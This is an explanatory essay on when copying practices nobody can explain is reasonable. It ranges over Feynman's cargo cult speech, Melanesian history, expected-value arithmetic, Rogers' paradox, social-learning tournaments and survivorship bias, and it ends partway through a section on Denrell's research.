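# Copying practices nobody can explain: cargo culting and reasonable imitation

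## What "cargo cult" means and what makes copying a bet

People copy many practices that neither they nor their teachers can explain. Suppose a new baker's employer tells her to rest the dough overnight. He has made good bread this way for years, but when she asks what the rest does, he can only answer that the bread comes out better. Resting the dough takes up shelf space in the cold room and delays the sale of each batch by a day, so she has to decide whether to follow him without an explanation.

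Her problem is one of instrumental rationality, which means choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given what one knows. This doesn't require her to understand dough. She wants good bread and knows a few things that bear on whether resting the dough overnight produces it, but she has to go to the trouble before she can be sure of the result. In that sense copying is a bet, and it can be worth making even at poor odds if the trouble is small enough compared with the benefit.

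A practice's mechanism is the chain of causes by which it produces its result. A causal channel is one particular route, known or only suspected, by which a practice might affect the outcome. The bread has several possible channels. The yeast may make more flavour in the longer time, the flour may take up more water, or cold dough may be easier to shape. The two bakers don't know which of these matters, or whether the cold does anything that the hours alone would not. Their practice is causally opaque, which means its users cannot tell which steps matter or why. A cereal chemist could probably explain much of it, so causal opacity depends on who is using the practice and what they know.

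### Feynman's runway

People who condemn this kind of copying often call it a cargo cult, a phrase they owe mostly to the physicist Richard Feynman. *Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974), his commencement address at the California Institute of Technology, describes South Sea islanders who had watched aircraft land with goods during the Second World War and wanted this to happen again. By his account, they laid out runways, lit fires along the sides, and sat a man in a wooden hut with two pieces of wood on his head for headphones and bars of bamboo for antennas. The form was perfect, but no aeroplanes landed. Feynman used the name "cargo cult science" for research that keeps to the outward forms of investigation but lacks something essential.

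Feynman thought the missing thing was a kind of integrity. He said researchers should report anything that might make their experiment invalid, including rival explanations and how they ruled them out. As an example, he described a psychologist named Young who tried in 1937 to train rats to enter the third door along from wherever he started them. The rats kept returning to the door where the food had been, even after Young repainted the doors, changed the smell after each run and covered the corridor. He finally found that they were going by the sound of the floor, and he could fool them only by setting the corridor in sand. Feynman complained that later experimenters took none of these precautions and went on running rats in the old way. Aubin (2025), in *Is Small Science Cargo Cult?*, notes that the exact experiment is difficult to trace, so it is safer to treat the story as an illustration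 than as history.

Those later experimenters lacked a check on their own results, which is different from lacking a theory of rats. Feynman opened the same address by tracing science to the habit of trying a remedy to see if it worked and dropping it if it didn't. Anybody can do that without knowing why the surviving remedies work. By this standard, the new baker has done nothing wrong so far, provided she checks how the bread turns out.

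The runway image combines two faults. The copy lacks whatever brings the planes, and the people waiting draw no conclusion when none arrive. Feynman's remedy of honesty addresses only the second, because it might have led people to stop waiting sooner but would not have made any planes land.

### The movements behind the metaphor

The islanders in this story are a composite at best. *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom, 2018), an encyclopedia entry by an anthropologist who studies the region, traces the term to November 1945, when a settler named Norris Mervyn Bird used it as a slur in *Pacific Islands Monthly*, a colonial news magazine. Bird worried that the war, a more liberal administration and poorly understood Christian teaching would unsettle the people of New Guinea. Anthropologists quickly adopted the label and applied it to earlier movements across Melanesia, the islands of the southwest Pacific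 from New Guinea to Fiji. One anthropologist eventually counted 185 such movements.

The movements called cargo cults differed a good deal. At Vailala, in Papua, people around 1919 expected their dead ancestors to return on a steamship full of goods, and they mimed Australian tea parties at tables decorated with flowers. On Tanna, in what is now Vanuatu, a shadowy figure called John Frum told his followers in the late 1930s to return to dancing and to drinking kava, which is mildly psychoactive. Presbyterian missionaries had tried to suppress both. He also foretold American help, and American forces arrived in 1942. On Manus, a former conscript named Paliau Maloat urged villages to pool their gardens and fishing grounds to advance economically. Some of his younger followers destroyed their property and waited for cargo planes. Paliau later won a seat in Parliament.

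All this happened under colonial rule, and much of it in reaction to that rule. Shirriff (2025), in *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor*, describes labour recruiters who kidnapped islanders, planters who flogged them, and a head tax that most people could pay only by working for Europeans. Officials jailed the prophets. Anthropologists have long disagreed about whether "cargo" stood for tinned food and axes, respect, salvation, or getting rid of the government. The disagreement matters for judging whether the rituals were rational, because a practice can only succeed or fail at some goal. The marching and drilling never brought a ship, but they might have united villages that used to fight each other, as the anthropologist Peter Worsley thought the movements did. Some movements were ruinous by any measure, with villagers killing their pigs, throwing away their money and neglecting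 their gardens, and some went hungry.

Several anthropologists doubt that "cargo cult" names a real category. McDowell (1988), in *A Note on Cargo Cults and Cultural Constructions of Change*, argues that cargo cults do not exist as a separate kind of event, citing how often observers could not tell whether they were looking at one. In the Tommy Kabu movement of the Purari delta, senior administrators saw economic development, while patrol officers on the spot saw a dangerous cult. McDowell did her own fieldwork among the Bun of New Guinea, who think of change as sudden and total. They planted each new cash crop with enthusiasm, hoping that this one would transform their lives, and neglected it when the first harvest brought in little money. An official might have praised the planting as enterprise, but McDowell argues that the same expectation lay behind both the planting and the rituals.

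Most anthropologists have since dropped the term, but Otto (2009), in *What happened to cargo cults?*, defends it as a way to mark out a field for comparison. Jolly, in *Agreeing to Disagree about Kago*, reports that even the two editors of a volume on such movements disagreed about the concept.

Runways and aeroplanes are a small part of this record, though the popular story treats them as all of it. The prophets expected ships far more often. Shirriff suspects that the familiar picture comes from *Mondo Cane*, a sensational Italian documentary of 1962 whose last segment shows a bamboo aeroplane on a mountaintop, bamboo control towers and torches lit along a runway at dusk. A Los Angeles cinema showed it two months before Feynman spoke, but Shirriff admits he cannot prove that Feynman saw it. The film also can't be the source of the whole picture, because Aubin found that the historian Hunter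 Dupree wrote about bamboo antennas in a 1961 complaint about science education. Aubin suggests that the source was Worsley's 1959 article in *Scientific American*, which gives the airfields some basis. It describes American troops landing in the New Hebrides and finding islanders hard at work on airfields, roads and docks for the ships and planes they expected from President Roosevelt.

### Whether to keep the phrase

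Shirriff, who writes mostly about computers, wants programmers to stop using the metaphor. He argues that the history they repeat is wrong and turns decades of oppression into a funny story about natives. He also thinks the phrase has become meaningless, because people on the programmers' forum Hacker News have applied it to microservices, layoffs, quantum computing and updating the copyright year. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Freakonomics, Nudge, etc.*, adds that the metaphor doesn't fit junk science in one respect, because the islanders were cut off from Western society, while many producers of junk science are well connected in universities and the press.

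Shirriff's readers replied on the same forum, in a thread with the same title as his post. KronisLV (2025) thought the phrase captures a real kind of behaviour and wanted an equally short substitute before giving it up. Others said they typically use it for a manager who has seen or heard of a practice elsewhere and imposes it on a team where it neither works nor makes sense to anyone. One commenter said the documented movements, with their mock radios and storehouses, fit the metaphor perfectly well.

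The best of these replies asks for a substitute term, and nobody in the thread quite supplied one. One suggestion was "imitation without understanding", but that would also criticize the new baker and everyone who rides a bicycle. The reply doesn't make the term's origin story true, and nothing will. People can keep using a term with a false origin if they stop treating the origin as information about Melanesians, but it's harder to keep using one that has two incompatible meanings.

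### Two kinds of copying under one name

Shirriff noticed the incompatibility himself. In Feynman's use, cargo cult science cannot work because it lacks the part that produces the result, just as wooden headphones carry no signal however well they are carved. Lindstrom (2013), in *Even More Strange Stories of Desire*, has the same use in mind when he summarizes the popular sense of the term as a genuine desire combined with an ineffective practice.

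Programmers, however, often apply the phrase to copying that works. The *Jargon File*, a glossary of their slang, defined cargo cult programming in 1991 as the ritual inclusion of code that serves no real purpose. The programmer will usually say that the extra lines get around some old bug, though nobody ever fully understood the bug or why the lines avoided it. Shirriff summarises this, a little too simply, as code that works but that its author does not understand.

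The program runs, but the copied lines may contribute nothing, and someone who doesn't understand the code can't tell a useless line from an essential one until somebody deletes it.

The two uses call for opposite advice. If the causal part is missing, copying the visible parts more carefully is wasted effort. If the practice works and only the explanation is missing, the copier may do well to carry on, whether or not they ever learn why it works. *Cargo-culting to success and understanding*, a programmer's blog post from 2012, describes doing this on purpose. When entering a new field, the programmer copies other people's work with only a dim view of the reasons behind it, and willingly takes on what the post calls technical, design and understanding debt. The post treats copying as dangerous when people do it without noticing, simply because they are social creatures.

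Building an airstrip can be either cargo culting or reasonable imitation. In 1966 the Miyanmin people of New Guinea cut one out of the forest with hand tools. A patrol came across it and found it usable, and Baptist missionaries then landed there every month with medicine and goods for a store. Shirriff tells the story in a footnote and repeats a remark that only its success kept the project from counting as a cargo cult. The Miyanmin needed a strip that was long and firm enough, and somebody with a plane and a reason to come, but they didn't need to know how an aircraft stays up.

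### Imitation as the start of skill

Chapman (2016), in *Upgrade your cargo cult for the win*, goes further in defending copying. He argues that the only way to begin a scientific career is by doing cargo cult science. A new doctoral student goes through the motions without seeing their point, gradually learns something about how and why they work, and eventually finds she is doing real science, though many people never get that far. Chapman thinks understanding an activity is often neither necessary nor sufficient for doing it well. His standard example is that almost nobody who rides a bicycle can describe one correctly.

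In Chapman's account, the imitation airports failed because the islanders had no place in the system that sends planes, and so missed the correction that a learner gets from working beside people who already know the job. Even if they had learned every procedure perfectly from manuals and videos, no airline would have used the field, because nobody had certified the crew. Better equipment would not have been enough, and it isn't always needed. Chapman once landed in Alaska on a dry river bed with the larger rocks cleared away and a shed the size of a closet. He also doesn't blame a lack of understanding, since he doubts that a competent ground crew understands much of what it does.

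Chapman offers cases and argument, not measurements, and his claim that almost all supposed science is cargo culting is far stronger than his cases support. The airport example does establish a narrower and more useful point, that the missing cause can lie outside the thing copied, where even the closest study of runways and headphones would not find it. The new baker is better placed because she works next to someone who will notice when her dough is wrong, even if he can't say what resting it overnight does.

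### Not knowing why and having no reason to believe

Suppose her employer has a second habit he can't explain, which is always turning the mixing bowl so its handle points at the door. One week the cold room breaks down, and the shop has to bake its dough on the day of mixing. The flour and the oven are the same, but the loaves come out dull and the regulars complain. Once the cold room is repaired, the bread is as good as it was before. In another week a temporary worker leaves the bowl facing any direction, and nobody can tell the difference.

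She is equally ignorant of the mechanism in both cases, but she now has some reason to think that the overnight rest works and none to think that the handle does. Her evidence isn't conclusive, since the weather may have changed that week, or the staff may have been rushed and shaped the loaves badly. Still, it is evidence that the rest works, even though it doesn't explain why. A critic may be right that she doesn't know why she rests the dough, but that alone doesn't settle whether she should.

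So defining cargo culting as copying without understanding includes too many people. A better definition is copying the visible form of a practice with a confidence that does not depend on evidence about its causes, setting or results. The baker who rests her dough but would stop if the bread were no better for it is not cargo culting, even if resting the dough turns out to do nothing. Suppose the owner of a chain hears that a famous bakery rests its dough, orders every branch to do the same and blames the staff for each bad batch. That is cargo culting, whether or not the practice works. The definition covers Feynman's experimenters, who ignored what Young had found about the floor. It excludes the programmer with the mysterious lines of code if that programmer would remove them after a fair test showed that the program ran just as well without them.

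## Comparing copying with doing nothing and with finding out for yourself

Suppose a baker across town tells the new baker to load her oven in an odd order. He says it has saved him a great deal of work, though he has no idea why. She thinks there is a 5% chance that it would work for her too, sparing her burnt trays and saving her about 100 hours over a year. She also sees a 1% chance that it would upset the morning routine and lose her 50 hours. Learning the new order would take two hours.

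She can weigh each result by its chance. Call the chance that the practice helps p and the benefit B, the chance that it harms q and the harm H, and the certain cost of copying C. On average, copying beats doing nothing when

pB − qH − C > 0.

In her case, copying is worth 2.5 hours: 5 hours (5% of 100), minus half an hour (1% of 50), minus the 2 hours it takes. Rearranging the terms shows that copying is worth the time and risk if its chance of working is above (C + qH)/B, the break-even probability, which is 2.5% here. She can't really tell a 4% chance from an 8% chance, but she only has to judge whether the chance is above 2.5%.

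The answer is sensitive to the cost and the risk, even if the 5% chance of saving 100 hours stays the same:

| Cost of learning | Chance of losing 50 hours | Value of copying | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1% | +2.5 hours | 2.5% |
| 10 hours | 1% | −5.5 hours | 10.5% |
| 2 hours | 10% | −2 hours | 7% |

Even in the favourable case, the new order will probably not help her. She can believe this and still be right to try it. She would be cargo culting only if she became more confident that it works because she had decided to try it.

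The chance p must be the chance that the practice itself causes the savings. If she would burn fewer trays anyway because a repairman has just fixed the oven door, those savings don't count. The rule also treats all hours as equal, so if losing 50 hours in the week before Christmas would hurt more than losing them in February, she should enter a larger H. It also assumes she commits all the time and takes on all the risk at once, but a trial she can stop early may be worth more.

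### What an explanation adds

The rule has no term for whether anyone can explain why a practice works. Two practices with the same chances, benefit, harm and cost are equally good bets, even if a chemist can explain only one of them. An explanation matters when it changes the chances. If the chemist points out that the odd loading order keeps the cooler trays away from the door, she might raise p from 5% to 15%, and copying would then be worth 12.5 hours. If the chemist adds that the order also blocks a vent, she should raise q.

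If an explanation has already raised p, giving the practice extra credit for being scientific counts the explanation twice. It is also double counting to mark a practice down for having no explanation when p is already low for that reason. She may also learn from an explanation how to get the same result with less work, but the shorter version is a different practice, with its own effort and chance of working.

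### Countless practices with a tiny chance of helping

This reasoning seems to justify far too much. Her employer's habit of pointing the handle of the mixing bowl at the door takes almost no effort to copy, and nobody can prove that it has no chance of improving the bread. If a tiny chance of a large benefit is enough, she should copy that too, and also hum to the yeast and wear a green apron. Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven makes it worth believing in God, faces a version of this problem. Critics reply that there might equally be a god who rewards disbelief.

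The reply works for the bowl. If she knows only that the direction of the handle might matter, pointing it away from the door is as likely to help as pointing it towards the door. The possible benefit and harm therefore cancel, leaving only the effort of keeping up the habit. With no reason to keep the habit, even that small effort is a reason to drop it.

Not every practice has such a neat opposite. Humming to the yeast might be slightly more likely to help than to harm. But she doesn't have time to hum, change her apron and do ten thousand other things before the shop opens, so she has to weigh each one against whatever else she could do with the time. She also can't tell a chance of one in ten thousand from one in ten million. The practice would be worth a thousand times more at the first chance than at the second, so any calculation of its value mostly reflects her guess.

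To single out one practice, she needs evidence that is more likely to turn up if it works than if it doesn't, and that doesn't support its opposite equally well. Suppose she gives the odd loading order a one in a thousand chance of helping and the same chance of harming. Then she hears the other baker's report, and judges that she would be 50 times as likely to hear it if the order helps as if it does nothing or harms. The chance that it helps rises to nearly 5%, and the chance that it harms stays at about one in a thousand. Whether 50 is a fair figure depends on how many other bakers tried the order and had nothing to report.

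The week without the cold room gave her evidence of this kind for the overnight rest. A bigger promise can't replace such evidence. If someone tells her that the handle will save a million hours instead of a hundred, B rises only because of the claim, and she has good reason to lower p by at least the same factor.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Averages are a fair guide as long as she can make up her losses later, but a poor one for a loss that ends the business. If she accepts a 1% chance of burning down the shop for each of 100 small improvements, the shop has about a 63% chance of burning down at some point, and after that the improvements are worth nothing.

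She could try to address this by making H large enough to cover everything she would lose afterwards. The answer then depends on q, which is usually the number she knows least about. If a practice seriously injures one user in 200, all 20 of her acquaintances who use it will be unharmed nine times out of ten, so she can learn very little about the danger from their good health. It therefore makes sense to decide separately, before adding up any benefits, how large a chance of ruin she would accept, and to look for direct evidence about the hazard. Knowing something about causes can be more useful here than a record of success. For example, someone who knows that flour dust can explode knows something about q that they could not have learned from 20 unharmed bakers.

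Experimenting for oneself also risks irreversible harm. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Alan Rogers, 1988) gives the example of rats, which learn what to eat by trying new foods and sometimes swallow poison. A rat that copied an elder's diet would be poisoned less often but would miss any food the elder had never tried.

### How copiers can end up no better off

So far the alternative to copying has been doing nothing, but the new baker could also work out a loading order for herself. Suppose this would take 8 hours of trials and give her a 12% chance of saving the same 100 hours. She would then save 12 − 8 = 4 hours on average, compared with 2.5 hours from copying, so copying a practice can be the wrong choice even if it passes the break-even test.

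Rogers showed that a population that copies isn't necessarily better off than one that doesn't, even though copying usually takes less effort than experimenting. He imagined a species called the snerdwump, living in an environment that changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps put effort into finding out which behaviour suits the present environment. Others copy a random member of the previous generation.

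This example uses round numbers in place of his symbols. The right behaviour earns 10 points. Anyone who finds it out for themselves loses 4 points, and anyone who copies loses none. In each generation there is a 10% chance that the environment changes and old answers become worthless.

A snerdwump that finds out for itself gets 10 − 4 = 6 points, whatever the others do. When copiers are very rare, they nearly always copy someone who found out the answer one generation ago. That answer is still good nine times in ten, so copiers average 9 points and natural selection favours them.

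As copiers multiply, more of them copy other copiers, and their information gets older. Let x be the share of copiers. The chance that someone found out a copied answer exactly n generations ago is xⁿ⁻¹(1 − x), because the answer has to pass through n − 1 copiers and start with one individual learner. The chance that the environment has not changed since then is 0.9ⁿ. Multiplying these chances and adding up the results for every n gives a copier's average score:

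10 × 0.9(1 − x) / (1 − 0.9x).

When half the population copies, copiers average about 8.2 points. When 95% copy, they average 3.1, and if everybody copied, the score would fall to zero because nobody would be checking the environment any more. The share of copiers grows when they average more than 6 points and shrinks when they average less, so it settles at 83%. Everyone then averages 6 points, the same as before anybody copied. Copiers still avoid the points lost in finding out for themselves, but they lose just as many by acting on outdated information.

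This result is called Rogers' paradox. *Model 18*, a programming tutorial on the evolution of social learning, simulates 10,000 agents with equivalent settings, and the share of copiers fluctuates around four fifths. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) models individuals who interact with their neighbours, and there copying can spread even while it lowers average fitness.

The paradox concerns the average over a population, and an individual copier has made no mistake. Copying is her better choice as long as fewer than 83% of the others copy. But the paradox gives her reason to ask the baker across town whether he discovered the loading order himself or learned it from someone else, and when anyone last compared it with another order.

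The value of copying also depends on how fast things change. Rogers, who advised some scepticism about this part of his argument, suggested that tradition may be a poor guide to what the Aché foragers of Paraguay should gather, because the available foods may change so quickly. Hunting techniques may be much easier to copy than to discover, and they should go out of date more slowly.

### Copying first and checking afterwards

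Rogers still thought human culture was obviously useful, and he wanted to know what his model lacked. Its snerdwumps don't prefer to copy successful individuals or beneficial behaviours. They never improve on what they copy, and they don't consider how good the available information is before deciding how to learn.

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) instead models copiers who experiment only if the copied behaviour fails, called critical social learners. In the example above, the copied answer works nine times in ten and earns the learner 10 points. The other time, the learner loses 4 points finding the new answer and ends up with 6. The average is 9.6 points, and it stays there when the whole population learns this way, because every generation ends up with the right answer.

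Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always does better than pure copying and typically does better than pure individual learning. It remains competitive with other strategies unless copying is very inaccurate or takes far more resources than experimenting, or the environment is highly variable. In the example, if checking for failure took more than 3.6 points off the learner's payoff, the strategy would lose its whole advantage over experimenting from the start. The new baker can check easily by counting burnt trays at the end of each day. Someone who copies a way of raising children, or of preparing for a rare flood, may wait years for a result and then find it hard to interpret.

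Checking results is only one way to be selective. According to *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, researchers have documented at least 26 social learning strategies since the 1980s, such as copying the majority or successful people. The study suggests that people may acquire many of these through ordinary learning from reward, without a special instinct for each.

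### A tournament of learning strategies

It's hard to compare so many possible strategies by algebra, so Rendell and colleagues held a computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000, described in *Why Copy Others?* (2010). They received 104 entries, mostly from academics. Two high-school students entered a strategy that came tenth.

Each entry was a set of instructions for simulated agents, who could choose among 100 behaviours. A few behaviours had high payoffs and most had low ones, and the payoffs changed over time. In each round an agent could "Innovate", learning a random new behaviour and its exact payoff; "Observe", learning what some other agent was doing and roughly what payoff it was getting, with a risk of error; or "Exploit", using a behaviour it already knew. Only "Exploit" produced a payoff. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their strategy. The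 organisers first matched the entries in pairs and then let the best ten compete together under a wide range of conditions.

The winner was *discountmachine*, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, which learned almost entirely by observing. This surprised the organisers. Innovating took no longer than observing, and 53% of the observations in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour. When Rendell and colleagues rewrote the winning strategy so that it learned only by innovating, it came last.

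They traced the advantage of copying to a filter. Agents normally used the best behaviour they knew, so anyone who watched them saw behaviours that had already been chosen over others. Even choosing between a few behaviours makes a large difference. With payoffs spread as they were in the tournament, the better of two random behaviours has an expected payoff 1.5 times the average, and the best of ten nearly three times. In simulations where copiers could not benefit from this filter, copying did badly.

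A good reason to favour one opaque practice over thousands of others is that someone has tested it against alternatives. If the baker across town tried several loading orders and kept the one that burnt the fewest trays, his choice carries information even if he can't explain it. It carries much less if he only ever used one order, or if he is part of an information cascade, where each person follows earlier choices and ignores their own evidence.

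*Discountmachine* also gave less weight to old information. Suppose a behaviour paid 8 points ten rounds ago, the average behaviour pays 2, and each payoff has a 5% chance of changing per round. The chance that the behaviour still pays 8 is about 60%, so the strategy's estimate would be 60% of 8 plus 40% of 2, or about 5.6 points. The baker could likewise move her estimate back towards the ordinary result as a success story ages.

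The tournament favoured copying more than real life often does. Each behaviour had the same payoff for everyone, agents knew the exact payoff of their own behaviour, and innovators picked new behaviours at random, whereas a baker who experiments would start with the more promising ideas. The problem Rogers had found also remained, because the entries that did best in competition tended to produce lower average payoffs when everyone in a population used them. Agents that only copied depended on others, or on lucky copying errors, for new behaviours.

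In *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024) ran a second tournament with 51 entries and a fourth move, which let agents improve a behaviour they already knew. They then tested a very simple copier that observed once and used the behaviour it saw for the rest of its life. It lost to entries that timed their improvements well while behaviours were still crude, but beat them once earlier agents had refined the common behaviours, since almost anything it might copy was then good. It also gained from those improvements without spending time making them. Here too the design favoured copying, because an attempt at improvement always succeeded. Blind copying would be riskier in a craft where attempts at improvement often make things worse.

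### How much better the other person has to be

The simulated agents in the first tournament could not choose whom to observe, but people can often see how someone else did and compare it with their own result. Copying anyone who did better can make people worse off, as the economist Karl Schlag showed in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, a 1996 working paper that became a journal article in 1998.

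In Schlag's model, people choose repeatedly among the same actions, each with an uncertain payoff. Between rounds, each person sees what one other person did and got, and nobody remembers earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that would never lower a person's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the payoff probabilities. Under the best of these rules, people switch actions only by copying what they have seen, never copy someone who did worse, and copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to how much better they did.

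Suppose one loading order always scores 90 out of 100. Another scores 100 four times in five but otherwise ruins the batch and scores 0, so it averages 80. If everyone copies anyone who did better, then when users of the two orders meet, the user of the steady order switches 80% of the time and the user of the risky order only 20%. People drift towards the worse order because it scores higher in most comparisons.

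Under Schlag's rule, people switch only 10% of the time when they see a lead of 10 points, and 90% of the time when they see a lead of 90 points. The user of the steady order now has an 8% chance of switching (80% of 10%), and the user of the risky order has an 18% chance (20% of 90%), so people drift toward the steady order, which is better on average. In a large population that follows the rule, most people end up using the best action that somebody was using at the start, but they never discover a better one that nobody had tried.

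Schlag's result depends on the strong assumptions that the same action has the same odds for everyone and that people know the highest and lowest possible payoffs. A real baker also remembers more than one round and can ask more than one colleague, so she can do better than switch at random. A small lead on a single occasion is still weak evidence, and an occasional disaster should still count in proportion to its size. Someone who only counts how often the other baker had the better day will miss this.

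### When people learn more by practising

Models can't show how well real people would do with the same time. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 570 students at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The students played a computer game in which they combined six basic resources to discover tools, used the tools to make logs, and built the logs into totem poles for points. A record listed the recipe for everything a player had discovered.

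Some students played alone for a single session of 50 minutes. Others played alone for four sessions of 25 minutes on separate days, starting each new session with their own record. A third set formed chains of four, in which each student played for 25 minutes and passed the record to the next. The rest played for 25 minutes in groups of two or four and could look at each other's records throughout.

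Derex and colleagues compared scores after equal amounts of total playing time, so four people playing for 25 minutes each counted the same as one person playing for 100. The students who came back alone on separate days scored higher than everyone else. After 100 minutes, they led the chains by about 285 points, with a 95% interval from 147 to 423.

Part of the reason is that players inherited instructions but not skill, and had to make each tool again before they could use it. By the fourth session, the returning students needed about 3 minutes for this, while the last members of the chains needed almost 9, even though they had fewer tools to make. The returning students could also remember which combinations had failed, which the records didn't show. In groups, players wasted time solving the same problems separately. The students who played for 50 minutes without a break tried fewer combinations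 in the second half, which suggests that they were tired or bored.

Copying can still be worthwhile despite this result. Scores in the chains rose from one student to the next, so those who inherited a record got further in their 25 minutes than those who started with nothing. Derex and colleagues doubt that equal total time is a fair comparison, since it gives the lone player four times as much practice as any member of a chain. The new baker can start from what the others found and still spend all her own hours on trials, so she doesn't have to choose between 100 hours of her own and 100 hours shared among four bakers. But if she expects to load the same oven for years, she should count the skill and the memory of failures she would gain from her own trials as part of their benefit, because the other baker can't pass those on with his loading order.

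## Judging what other people's success and numbers show

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a star basketball player who practises hard in the off-season, prefers a certain brand of sneaker, keeps to a sleep schedule, prays before games, takes special vitamins and likes carrots. Any of these might help explain his success, and someone new to the game can't tell which. In *The Secret of Our Success*, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes at length, Henrich argues that such learners follow the rule "if in doubt, copy it". They copy the star's habits, style and even goals, though they may give more weight to whatever looks relevant to basketball.

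Henrich thinks this rule served people well when survival depended on skills that took decades to learn. Hunters are strongest in their twenties but bring home the most food at around 30, so a young hunter had much to gain from an older one. Beginners also struggle to judge who is good, just as someone who has never played music can't easily tell a decent performer from a great one, so they look for people others already respect. Henrich calls this respect prestige and distinguishes it from the fear people have of a powerful chief.

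Eating carrots takes little effort, and a learner who copies all six of the star's habits will copy the right one if it is among them. But the star may owe most of his success to something not on the list, such as his height or a coach who noticed him at twelve. The learner also isn't watching the many players who practised all summer and ate carrots but never made a professional team.

Advertisers believe that prestige persuades people. Henrich notes that an insurance company pays the basketball player LeBron James millions for his endorsement, though playing basketball doesn't qualify him to judge insurance. Slate Star Codex wonders why, if so, campaigns in which basketball players warn schoolchildren about drugs fail so often. Henrich also cites Angelina Jolie's newspaper article about her preventive mastectomy, after which women from Britain to New Zealand filled clinics asking for genetic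 tests. But Jolie gave a medical reason, so they may have been responding to that as well as to her fame. None of these cases shows that copying prestigious people leads to good choices.

### Founders who get up at five

Suppose a magazine correctly reports that 80 of 100 successful founders get up at five in the morning. These 100 are the only successes among 10,000 people who started companies. The magazine did not interview the 9,900 who failed, 7,900 of whom also got up at five.

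| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up at five | 80 | 7,900 | 1.00% |
| Up later | 20 | 2,000 | 0.99% |

Even if getting up early caused the whole difference, it would produce about one extra success for every 8,000 founders who did it. The difference is probably chance, because if just one of the 80 had failed, the late risers would have come out slightly ahead. The magazine found so many early risers because most founders in this example get up at five, whether or not their companies succeed.

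Survivorship bias is the error of judging a practice by its visible successes while its failures are hidden. Successes alone can still be informative, as Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) show with some short algebra in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*. People with a habit succeed more often than people without it exactly when the habit is more common among the successful than among everyone who tried. A reader who already knows what share of all founders get up at five therefore needs only a fair sample of the successful ones. In the example, she would compare 80% with 79.8% and see little reason to copy the habit.

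Readers rarely know the second number, and the sample is rarely fair because authors choose which successes to write about and which of their many features to mention. The bestseller *Good to Great* found seven characteristics that 11 great companies had in common. A writer who wanted to recommend sleeping late could also pick 11 examples from the 20 successful late risers in the table.

### What a few success stories do to readers

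Lifchits and colleagues tested whether such selected stories change what people believe when money is at stake. They recruited 1,650 people online and asked them to bet on which of two unnamed founders had started a "unicorn", a young company worth more than a billion dollars. One founder had graduated from college and the other had dropped out. A correct bet paid a dollar, twice what participants received for taking part.

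Before betting, one group saw five unicorns with founders who had graduated. A second group saw the same five companies, but with founders who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. Each company had at least one founder of each kind. For Spotify, the first group read about Martin Lorentzon, who graduated, and the second about Daniel Ek, who didn't. The researchers gave no reason why a degree should help or hurt.

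Among people who saw examples of graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw examples of dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples.

These people had all been warned that plenty of unicorns had founders of the other kind. They had to answer questions showing that they understood how one-sided the examples were, and to acknowledge that the founders in the bet would come from a representative database. The main analysis covers only the 1,317 people who passed these checks, but the results were similar with everyone included. The warnings didn't cancel the effect of the examples. They may have reduced it, but the experiment can't show by how much, since nobody saw the examples without the warnings.

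A forced choice can exaggerate a small change of mind, because someone with no opinion still has to bet on one founder or the other, and a slight nudge is enough to decide which. Lifchits and colleagues therefore also asked people how confident they were, and put the answers on a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate). The average was 45 among people who had seen graduates and −21 among those who had seen dropouts, so the effect wasn't limited to a few undecided people. Even in the group that saw no examples, 74% were at least fairly confident.

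Many participants gave explanations of their own, such as that graduates have shown persistence or that dropouts are creative. These explanations mostly favoured whichever kind of founder the participant had seen. Among people who gave an explanation, 85% of those who had seen graduates explained why a graduate would do better, compared with 38% of those who had seen dropouts. A person therefore learns very little from finding that she can explain a success story.

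### Failures that leave no trace

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, has spent much of his career on the cases that people don't see. Krakovsky (2004), in a profile for Stanford's business school, reports that he liked to tell his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. He thought much business advice rested on comparisons as poor as crediting those executives' success to toothbrushing. For example, popular authors had praised companies for concentrating on a single core product, but Kodak and Xerox had also done this and performed badly.

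Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that others doubted. Denrell thought that spectacular failure would also require these qualities, because a bad project loses the most money when its founder won't give up and keeps persuading others to invest.

Missing failures can hide useless practices among useful ones, and they can also make a harmful practice look like the best available. For example, half of 200 bakeries might grow slowly and earn 50,000 a year each, while the other half borrow heavily to expand. Fifty of the borrowers earn 90,000 each, and the other fifty lose 10,000 each and close. Borrowing is the worse choice, with an average result of 40,000. But anyone who visits only the bakeries that are still open will find that the borrowers earn 90,000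 and the others earn 50,000.

Closed businesses are hard to visit, and firms that drop a bad strategy seldom publicise it. Similarly, companies promote managers whose risks succeeded and dismiss those whose risks failed, so ambitious juniors see only the successes. People may also never hear about a diviner's wrong predictions.

Some experts on best practice told Denrell that they saw no need to look at failures because they were interested in success. But collecting the failures is not always enough. According to Krakovsky, Denrell found that people describe the same behaviour as visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it doesn't. An interviewer who asks failed founders about their "recklessness" and successful ones about their "vision" will conclude that the two groups behaved differently. It is safer to describe what each person did before finding out how it ended.

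### Why the best performer may not be the most skilled

Denrell and Liu published a model in 2012 in which copying whoever did best can be a mistake, even with the failures included. It covers activities where success makes further success more likely, as when a song gets more airtime because it is already popular.

The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, describes a simulation in which five million players each went through 50 rounds, and each round was either a success or a failure. Players differed in skill and in how strongly one result affected the next. For some players, a success made another success much more likely, and a failure made one much less likely. The players with the best records were often less skilled than those just below them.

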